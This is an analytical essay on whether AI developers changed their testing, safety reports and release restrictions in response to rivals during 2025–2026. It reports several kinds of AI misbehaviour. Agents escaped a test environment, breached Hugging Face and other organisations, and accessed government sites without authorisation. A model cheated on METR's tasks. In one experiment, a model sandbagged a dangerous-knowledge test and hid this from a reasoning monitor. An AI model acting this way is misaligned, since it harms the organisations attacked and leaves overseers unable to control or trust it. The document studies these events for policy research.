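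Some changes only look like relaxed safeguards. A less capable model needs less protection, and a more precise filter can refuse fewer legitimate requests while stopping the same attacks. Better tools can also shorten testing without weakening it. A developer could demonstrate this by planting known faults in a model and running the old and new procedures on it. If three months of manual testing and two weeks of automated testing each find 18 of 20 planted faults, the shorter procedure is probably about as good at finding faults of that kind. Tighter safeguards can also mislead, since a developer that is short of chips may limit access and describe the limit as a safety measure.

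New models are usually more capable than the ones they replace, so protection has to improve just to keep the risk constant. A follower reassured by a rival might therefore add less protection than it otherwise would have, without removing any. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026. If so, it did not cut those safeguards, but it could still have added less protection than the new capabilities required.

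Developers can also change some safeguards much faster than others. Changing who has access to a model can take only hours, but outside testing takes days or weeks, and retraining a model to refuse more requests can take longer still. When two launches are a few days apart, the second developer could have changed only its access limits, filter settings and last days of testing in response to the first.

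### Testing time

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The newspaper's eight sources were OpenAI staff and outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) linked the change to OpenAI's efforts to keep its competitive edge.

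OpenAI replied that it used automated tools and tested near-final versions of its models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Better tools could explain shorter tests, but the reported reply included no comparison of the old and new methods on the same model.

System cards (the safety reports that developers publish with their models) and outside testers' own reports give more precise figures. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the reports that give the time testers had, and the table shows a selection. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation.

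| Model | Launch | Tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various outside experts | About 10 weeks before launch |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks by METR's account |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
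| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures call for some caution. miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and checked only some of the entries. The list also leaves out every model whose testing time nobody published, and a tester who had access for a week may have spent less than a week testing.

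METR's entries are the easiest to compare because the tester is the same. Its time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week to three weeks during 2025, then fell to two, whereas growing competition would produce a steady decline. The shortest period was for o1-preview, which OpenAI launched before any rival sold a comparable reasoning model, so OpenAI could not have been hurrying to respond to one, though it may have been hurrying to stay ahead.

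Short tests can also make a model look less capable than it is. METR said it tested o3 in "a relatively short time" and that more effort would probably bring out higher performance, according to a digest of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. If so, a rival that relied on the published results would underestimate o3's capabilities.

UK AISI had 8 days to test Anthropic's Opus 4.5 but only 3 working days to test Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. However, the US government's testers had one week for each model, so Anthropic did not cut everyone's time. Anthropic also launched Opus 4.6 before OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, so if it was hurrying because of OpenAI, it was trying to get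 ahead of that launch.

Under the European code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. METR had close to that long for GPT-5, which it received four weeks before release.

More frequent releases make testing times per model harder to compare. By Segreto's count, the average gap between OpenAI's flagship models fell from 103 days to 35. Thirty days of testing per model at the old rate adds up to about 106 days a year, and ten days per model at the new rate adds up to about 104. A developer could therefore cut testing per model by two thirds and still do nearly as much testing in a year. Ten days might be enough for a minor update, but not for a model with substantially new abilities.

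Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers said in July 2026 they were getting days instead of weeks to test models. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said testers had to stay on good terms with the companies because the companies gave access voluntarily. Testers who depend on a company's goodwill may be slow to complain in public, so published complaints could understate the problem.

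Some evaluators want developers to test models during training, because a dangerous model could do harm before release. If developers did this, a short test just before launch would no longer mean that they had tested less overall.

Access can improve even if testers have less time. METR (2026) assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and received the final version, the model's unedited reasoning and reports of incidents inside OpenAI. It did not publish how long it had for testing. METR estimated that the model could complete half of software tasks that would take a skilled person 11.3 hours if its attempts to cheat counted as failures, or more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust, and more testing time alone would not have settled how to treat the cheating.

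GPT-6 Astra shows why internal and outside testing need separate records. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI had "a limited amount of testing time" for one evaluation and could not finish testing how well monitors could follow the model when it worked as an agent.

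There is good evidence that outside testers often have less time than they did with GPT-4, but no published figures connect a particular cut in testing time to a particular rival's launch.

### Late and missing safety reports

Fortune (2025) reported that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, although critics said the company had promised the US government and an international summit that it would publish one. The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, about three weeks later. A longer report followed in late June, and in August British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay, according to Fortune (2025). Critics also complained that Meta's report on Llama 4 was thin.

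A late report does not prove that testing was late. Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, told Fortune that Google might not have finished its tests before launch, or might have finished them but withheld the results until the model was available to all users. The first explanation would suggest competitive pressure, while the second is a publishing policy that Google could follow whatever its rivals did. In its April model card, Google promised a detailed report once the Gemini 2.5 models became generally available, which supports the second explanation. But Google published the card after the criticism had begun, so the stated policy could have been a justification after the fact.

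According to Dataconomy (2025), Thomas Woodside, another critic, pointed out that Google had last published results of dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model announced that February. Because Google was already publishing late in 2024, its slowness in 2025 is poor evidence that it was responding to a rival's launch that year.

Missing reports matter more for what followers can learn, because rivals then see the decision to release but not the evidence behind it, as in the basic cascade model. When Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025, it could see that Google had judged Gemini 2.5 Pro fit to release but could not read Google's test results. Nothing suggests that Google's decision influenced Meta's, but a developer that did rely on it could not have checked the reasoning.

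In 2026, OpenAI usually published a system card on launch day, though not for every version. Its card for GPT-5.4 covered the Thinking version but not GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI released the Astra card with the model on 3 September, and by the end of the month had corrected scores on health tests, clarified the limits of its alignment tests and removed a chart it thought confusing. A rival that read the card only on launch day would have missed these changes.

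Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out the company's approach to the model's safety on 13 October. The 13-day delay mattered less than in 2025 because only a small group of testers could use Argon at first.

### How restricted access spread

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a few trusted organisations. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the browser maker Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the public could use it. The paper also reports that UK AISI found Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete every step of a simulated network intrusion.

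OpenAI restricts features more than the model itself. It began offering vetted security professionals wider access in February, two months before Mythos Preview. Ordinary Astra users get a version that refuses most offensive security work, while approved defenders can use a setting called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, ordinary Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration attack for a known flaw, and Daybreak Blue completed 92%. In a separate test of advanced cyber work, even Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of requests.

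Google initially restricted Argon to vetted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program and set no date for general release (BOL News, *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*). It planned to extend access to AI Ultra subscribers once it considered the model robust enough (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*).

Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* says Google's rollout "mirrors" Anthropic's. Several causes could explain the resemblance, but competitive pressure alone is unlikely to, because a company that restricts its best model gives up sales, at least for a time.

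Government actions could have affected the later releases. In June, Washington forced Anthropic to briefly suspend its Mythos and Fable models, and it later set up a voluntary process for vetting powerful models before release. Google took part in that process with Argon, and officials had already asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. But Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview two months before the suspension. Google could also have given officials early access without making everyone except cyber defenders wait, and it presented the decision to make them wait as its own.

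**Similar capability.** OpenAI's safety framework had called for stronger safeguards at the Critical level since April 2025, a year before Mythos Preview. OpenAI attributed Astra's restrictions to tests showing that the model had reached that level, and said in August that it was applying the same principle as when its models approached a biological threshold in 2025. Its other launches support this account. On 22 September, it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it rated High rather than Critical, with the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. OpenAI knew the same things about its rivals then as it had when it released Astra 19 days earlier, and the main difference was in what the models could do.

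A developer could also have decided to restrict access without copying a rival. Landolt and colleagues model a single company choosing when to give a new AI model to defenders and attackers. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it, while attackers need only find the flaw and exploit it. If both sides get the AI model on the same day, attackers keep the advantage of having fewer steps. Early access gives defenders a head start, and it is also the company's best policy in this analysis. That result depends on the assumption that the company values defenders' welfare, and Landolt and colleagues based their estimates of AI capability on the judgements of a panel of language models.

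Extended to several companies, this argument implies that a follower would have less reason to restrict its model if attackers could already use an equally capable one from a rival. The restriction would then give defenders little head start. Google still restricted Argon after OpenAI had released Astra, but the public version of Astra refused most offensive work, so attackers did not have unrestricted use of it.

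**Learning about danger.** Anthropic's early users may still have taught other developers something. The Firefox results showed what such a model could do to widely used software, and a company finishing a similar model had reason to notice. To show that Google learned from the results, a researcher would need a release plan for Argon written before April and a more cautious one written afterwards that cited them. The similarity between the policies is weak evidence, because staged release is an old idea that OpenAI had used for GPT-2 in 2019. Unusual shared details, such as the same eligibility rules or waiting period, would be better evidence of copying.

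For OpenAI, similar capability is the best-supported explanation. The evidence about Google is weaker, though Google also said that capabilities "at this level" required a phased approach.

### Whether anyone has announced a relaxation

No developer appears to have announced that it lowered the safeguards on a model because of a rival's release. The closest case is Anthropic's February 2026 policy change, but Anthropic did not announce weaker protection for any particular model. OpenAI's public documents on Astra describe stronger safeguards and do not cite a rival's release as a reason.

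This silence is stronger evidence about OpenAI than about most other developers, because OpenAI promised in April 2025 to acknowledge publicly any use of its competitor clause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 20% chance that a developer had lowered its safeguards in response to a rival. Silence reduces that chance to about 5% if the developer would have announced the change 80% of the time, but only to about 18% if it would have announced it 10% of the time.

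Even OpenAI's promise does not cover the comparison with other companies' models that its safety advisers make in ordinary decisions.

### A before-and-after comparison

Without announcements, researchers have to infer developers' reasons from changes between one model and the next. For each release, they would record the following.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The model's capability rating in each area of risk | Indicates how much protection it needed |
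| When each outside tester had access, and to which version | Distinguishes less testing from earlier testing |
| The old and new models' scores on the same safety tests | Shows whether the protection improved |
| Who could use which features on the first day and a month later | Captures the safeguard that a developer can change fastest |
| The dates of the safety report and any corrections | Shows what rivals could have known |
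| Rivals' releases since the previous model, with their safeguards and any reported misuse | Identifies the news that the developer could have responded to |
| New testing tools, chip shortages, incidents and government requests | Helps rule out other causes |

The researchers would then compare developers that had different reasons to respond to a rival. Suppose that after a rival's launch, a developer with the same customers cuts outside testing from 20 days to 12, while developers with other customers cut theirs from 20 days to 17. Three of the eight lost days look like an industry-wide trend, which leaves five to explain. If the developer cut those five days only from tests in an area where the rival's model had a good record, learning would be a plausible cause. If it cut them from tests of every kind, competitive pressure would be more likely.

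OpenAI's documents allow a partial comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra. Between those two releases, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, so OpenAI had rivals to respond to. GPT-6 Sol is a useful third case because its capability ratings did not change. The percentages show how often each model refused to help when an attacker used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals.

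| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity rating | High | Critical | High |
| Biological and chemical rating | High | High | High |
| Cyber jailbreaks refused | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% |
| High-risk biology jailbreaks refused | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% |
| Other safeguards | Filters, misuse monitoring and account checks | Adds monitoring for actions the user did not authorise | Same set as GPT-5.6 Sol |

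OpenAI did not relax its cyber protections after the July releases, which it might have done if those launches had persuaded it that such models were safe. It added monitoring with the model whose cyber rating had risen, although it also drew on what it had learned from its own agents' breach of Hugging Face.

Biology refusals rose sharply in both new models although the biological rating stayed the same. Scores rose in every area tested, so improved training is a simpler explanation than OpenAI having learned of a new danger. The table exaggerates the improvement, because attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. In SecureBio's separate test of the models with their safeguards, the share of harmful biology requests refused rose from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82.9% for Astra, while the share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%.

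Monitoring of models' reasoning became less effective even though OpenAI hadn't cut it. In one experiment, OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only their reasoning caught Sol nearly every time but caught Astra less than 11% of the time. Astra was better at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. Researchers who only listed safeguards would miss this loss, and those who only measured the monitor's performance might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had chosen to weaken it.

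The comparison reveals little about competitive pressure because OpenAI did not publish how long most outside testers had with either model. UK AISI's shortage of time is consistent with pressure, but OpenAI's delay of several weeks suggests the opposite. Even a complete record for OpenAI would not show whether it would have added more protection if its rivals had released nothing that summer. Researchers would need the same information from Anthropic, Google and developers with less at stake commercially to find that out. The dates of outside tests would be the easiest missing information to provide, since developers already know them and could include them in every system card.

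## How developers reacted to a rival's incident, pause or withdrawal

A rival's bad news separates learning from competitive pressure better than its launches do, because the two can push a developer in opposite directions, as they did in Krieger's study of failed drug trials. If a rival's model causes harm, a developer that learns from the incident should test more or release later, since its own model may have the same fault. A developer that cares only about its market position has no such reason to wait. In Choi and colleagues' model, news of such an incident can outweigh even a clean result from the developer's own test.

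A rival's pause is weaker evidence of danger than an incident, because companies also pause for unrelated reasons, such as a chip shortage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a training method it shares with a rival is dangerous. The rival would pause 60% of the time if the method were dangerous and 20% of the time if it were not. A pause would then raise the developer's estimate to 43%. If the rival also had a 40% chance of pausing for some unrelated reason, the same pause would raise the estimate only to 27%.

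### A weaker rival can mean more haste or less

Competitive pressure can fall when a rival postpones a launch and rise when it withdraws a product people already rely on. For example, a developer with a finished model could spend another month on tests, which would prevent problems worth 20 units. If a rival is about to launch, waiting would lose the developer 30 units, because many customers would sign up with the rival and stay there, so the developer releases. If the rival postpones its launch, waiting would lose only a month's sales, say 10 units, so the developer tests. If the rival instead withdraws a product that people already rely on, they need a replacement at once. Waiting might then lose the developer 40 units, so it releases.

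| Rival's news | What it reveals about hazard | Learning predicts | Competitive pressure predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its model causes harm but stays on sale | Much, if the models are similar | Delay, or checks for the same fault | Little change |
| It withdraws a product for a reason unrelated to risk | Little | No change | Faster releases |
| It postpones a launch for a reason unrelated to risk | Little | No change | Slower releases |
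| It postpones a launch because tests found a fault | Some | Delay, or checks for the same fault | Slower releases |

In the last case, the developer would delay its release under either explanation, so a researcher would have to look at how it used the time. If it searched for the rival's particular fault instead of running its usual tests, that would point to learning rather than reduced competitive pressure.

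A developer may become more cautious because it has learned about a hazard, because it has learned how regulators and reporters treat an incident, or because it is competing for staff. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that when recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. A rival that copied an Anthropic pause to attract recruits would be slowing down because of competition.

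### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and briefly suspended it later that month because of US export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. This is the year's closest example of a product being withdrawn for a reason unrelated to any harm it had done. Other developers may have inferred from the order that officials considered such models powerful, but it did not reveal a fault they could look for in their own. thezvi's *AI #172* noted that people were already arguing about Fable's safeguards in its first week, so a rival that became more cautious might have been reacting to that dispute rather than to the suspension.

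If rivals were responding to competitive pressure, we would expect them to hurry to serve Fable's customers. *AI #173*, thezvi's roundup the following week, included GLM-5.2, a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The US order did not bind Zhipu, and the timing roughly fits. But calling the launch a response would require evidence that Zhipu changed its date after customers lost access to Fable.

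OpenAI probably had more to gain, but it moved in the opposite direction because officials had asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. It may have wanted Fable's customers, but it was not free to pursue them. The episode is good evidence of a common shock, since one government held up two companies' models in the same month, but it does not test the effect of competitive pressure.

### The breach of Hugging Face and the disclosures that followed

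In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Other developers then disclosed their own incidents. The dates below come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, except for Anthropic's halt, which the company described at the end of August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models carried out the breach |
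| 23 July | Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organisations |
| 5 August | Meta's hacking incident, involving its Muse model, becomes public |
| 18 September | Google discloses that Gemini hacked three companies in May |

Anthropic's halt is the year's best evidence that a developer learned about a hazard from a rival. It came two days after OpenAI's announcement and a week before Anthropic disclosed any breach of its own. Anthropic stopped the same kind of activity that had gone wrong at OpenAI, as we would expect if it had learned from the incident. Competition is a weaker explanation, because stopping tests doesn't win customers. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Such rare failures are easy to miss, and OpenAI's announcement gave Anthropic a reason to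 look for them.

Anthropic may also have wanted to find any problem before a reporter or regulator asked. The halt and the review would look the same either way, so only messages from those two days could show which concern came first. Anthropic later paused some training as well, and *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compared this step with OpenAI's. By then Anthropic had its own breaches to learn from, so the training pause is weaker evidence that it learned from OpenAI.

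The halt did not extend to releases, since Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 on sale at about the same time. A company can consistently decide that its test environments are leaky while keeping its view of the model it sells, because customers use the model under different controls. Only a change in its view of the released model is relevant to a claim about release cascades.

Meta attributed its incident to a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access during testing by Irregular, a security contractor. If Irregular used the same setup for other developers, one mistake could have caused several incidents, and they would have come to light together even if no developer had learned from another. Meta also had less reason to doubt its model if it believed the contractor's settings were at fault.

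Google's incidents happened about two months before the Hugging Face breach. The company disclosed them 59 days after OpenAI's announcement, following an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Press scrutiny explains the timing of the disclosure better than learning from OpenAI's announcement does. If the announcement did prompt Google to search its records in July, as Anthropic had, Google waited weeks to disclose what it found.

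Amodei has said that a rival's incident changed his view, but no developer appears to have said the same about a rival's good record. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had convinced him that companies must improve their models more slowly. One was how fast AI had advanced since the summer. The other was OpenAI's incident, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The article also reported his warning that within six to 12 months more powerful agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

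Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported that Amodei also admitted to similar, less serious incidents at Anthropic, which he blamed partly on poor filtering of broken training environments. The admission makes his account more credible and means that his fears were not based only on OpenAI's incident.

Anthropic's releases showed no matching change. It launched Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, on the same day as new OpenAI models. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*, remarked, "I thought we were supposed to be slowing down the frontier." Infobae observed that Anthropic committed on its own only to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, while any slowing depended on others. A developer that had learned about a hazard but still feared its competitors would behave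 like this. However, Anthropic must have largely finished Opus 5.5 before Amodei published the essay, so one launch is poor evidence that the company ignored its own argument.

The essay can also be read as commercially motivated. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A slowdown that all developers followed would help preserve Anthropic's lead, so a company with no new fears might have proposed the same thing.

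### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI paused training because of what its own agents had done, so its pauses are not evidence that it learned from a rival. They are relevant because other developers could respond to them. Rivals could have known about the first pause by 30 July, when Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman's statement that the breach had forced the company to pause training.

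On 18 August, OpenAI described its response to the breach. It had immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then gradually resumed the work. It had also paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

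OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after describing its pause, although the safety work had delayed the model by several weeks. A researcher who recorded only that OpenAI had "paused" might wrongly expect a long gap in its releases. A pause in training may not affect customers for months, and a company can make up some of the time later. Rivals who understood this had little reason to think that OpenAI's customers had suddenly become easier to win.

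PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* described OpenAI as slowing down and Meta as speeding up. If Meta sped up because OpenAI had slowed down, that would strengthen the case for competitive pressure, since a company behind the leaders has the most to gain while they pause. Ignorance of the danger would not explain such a choice, because Meta had just had an incident of its own. But Meta might have been following a schedule it had set in the spring. Its launch plans from before 30 July would show whether OpenAI's pause changed that schedule.

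OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in late September. It had just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

By then, public pledges had made any rival's reaction hard to interpret. In late July, more than 1,000 employees across the major AI companies had signed a petition calling for a mechanism to slow development. The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that Altman told staff in early September that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with other companies, though some might refuse. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis among the backers of Amodei's proposal. A company that slowed down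 in late September could have been keeping a promise or calming its staff, as well as learning from OpenAI's latest trouble.

The pledges were also hard to check. According to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026), Altman said pacing did not mean stopping, but that progress should be slower than it could be. Launch dates cannot confirm such a slowdown, because outsiders do not know how fast the company could have gone. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk expected research to continue at the same speed but thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If he is right, release dates could show a slowdown while the models inside the companies kept improving. OpenAI had done the opposite in August, when it paused some training shortly before a major launch.

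A chip shortage may also have influenced OpenAI. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra had strained the company's computing capacity, and that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Pausing a training run can free chips to serve customers, so a pause that month may have been less of a sacrifice for OpenAI than it appeared.

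### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the public in a statement quoted by the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. This was more useful to other developers than most news about hazards, because it identified a fault and linked it to an ability they were probably also trying to improve.

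OpenAI had never put the model on sale, so its customers lost nothing and the original Astra remained available. We would therefore expect rivals responding to competitive pressure to feel a little less urgency, and rivals learning from OpenAI's experience to check whether their own agents had become too persistent, and perhaps launch later.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days later, with access for vetted cyber defenders. It could hardly have arranged such a programme in two days, and it restricted Argon because of the risk that people would misuse the model, not the risk that the model would disobey them. The best explanation is that Google had already fixed its plans. Google then launched Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic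 released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

These dates give no sign that either company relaxed or became more cautious, but they would not show extra tests for persistence that left launch dates unchanged. OpenAI returned with GPT-6.2 on 17 November, 50 days after shelving the earlier model. Rivals who expected such a short gap would have had little reason to change their plans.

Politics may explain the date of OpenAI's announcement, which came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Technology companies faced pressure to answer for how people could abuse their models. Anthropic and several other companies signed an agreement with Trump to police their own models. If Google or Anthropic added safeguards that autumn, they may have been responding to the same political pressure as OpenAI rather than to the faults of GPT-6.1.

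### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November, news organisations reported that Anthropic had delayed its next model. Amodei (2026) announced several decisions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports them separately. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. It also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and limited internal use of one model while testing continued.

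Amodei said that no specific incident or security concern had caused the training delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If so, rivals could learn little from it about the risks of their own models. They could potentially learn more from the postponed releases, because Anthropic wanted to get better at detecting misuse first. A rival that had learned from this would test its own misuse detection before its next launch. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models both internally and commercially.

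The news about training was public before it made headlines. As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, Anthropic had told investors in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month. Between the prospectus and the essay, Google launched Carbon and Neon and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2. A researcher who dated the news to the prospectus would find three rival launches soon afterwards and might conclude that competitors had taken advantage, but all three came before the essay.

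On either date, those launches would not be a response to the training delay. If Anthropic starts training a model in January instead of November, that leaves no gap in the market until the model would otherwise have gone on sale, probably well into 2027. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If rivals intend to exploit the delay, the evidence should appear in their releases next year.

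Outsiders also cannot verify the delay directly because, as Tech Trenches notes, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. Tech Trenches still considers it likely that something did move, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic had also already moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 others were following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued.

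OpenAI published its own proposal for limits on superintelligence a few hours after Amodei's essay. The speed suggests that OpenAI had a text ready or wanted some of the attention, and it announced no change to a launch date in the proposal. Anthropic's new waiting period would be a better test of whether developers imitate each other. The company will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on more capable successors until 14 days after training it. If another developer adopted exactly 14 days, it would probably have copied the number. Researchers would still need its records to tell whether it did so out of concern about the danger, to please recruits, or in anticipation of the legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants.

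### An event study with its rules fixed in advance

An event study measures how far an outcome departs from what was expected after news released on a known date. Economists often apply the method to share prices, but it can mislead when something else affects the price on the same day. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's second essay, ABC News reported, but Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy.

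For AI releases, the researcher should publish the following rules before looking at how anyone reacted.

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Events | All rival incidents, pauses and withdrawals in the period, sorted by whether they reveal a hazard |
| Date | The first public disclosure, including company filings |
| Window | 14 days for changes to testing and training, 90 days for changes to releases |
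| Comparison | Developers or products that do not share the rival's technology |
| Main outcome | Days between the launch date planned before the event and the actual launch |
| Other outcomes | Testing time, paused training runs and limits on access |
| Exclusions | A developer leaves the study once it discloses a similar incident of its own |

The same rules should apply to the weeks before each event, because if developers had already begun to delay their models before the event, the news cannot have caused the whole delay.

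Suppose a rival's coding agent causes harm, and other developers then postpone their own agents by an average of 20 days and their image generators by 8. The 8 days common to both products might come from a new government demand. The other 12 days are specific to agents, but they combine the effects of learning and competition, because the incident also changes the market for agents.

To separate those effects, the researcher needs a second event that hurts the rival commercially without revealing a hazard. OpenAI's halt to new Pro subscriptions is a possible example. Suppose that after such an event developers release their agents 5 days earlier relative to their image generators. If both events give competitors the same commercial opening, the estimated effect of learning is a delay of 12 − (−5) = 17 days. This estimate would still include learning about tolerance, and the researcher would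 need the developers' written risk assessments to separate it.

The main outcome has to be a change from a planned release date, because actual release dates vary too much. If four rivals each launch at random, once every 40 days on average, each has a 47% chance of launching nothing in the 30 days after an incident. The chance that all four launch nothing is 5%, but it would not be unusual for two or three to launch nothing.

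The events of 2026 also came too close together for a researcher to separate their effects on release dates. A 90-day window opening on 21 July runs to 19 October and includes the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google, the announcements of both OpenAI training pauses, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. A researcher could still examine quick decisions, such as Anthropic's halt to external cyber evaluations, one at a time.

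Future incidents would be more useful if someone outside the companies already had the developers' launch plans. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and those evaluators could keep dated, unpublished copies of each schedule. thezvi reports that the companies have so far given less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property, so the evaluators might have to ask for the schedules specifically.
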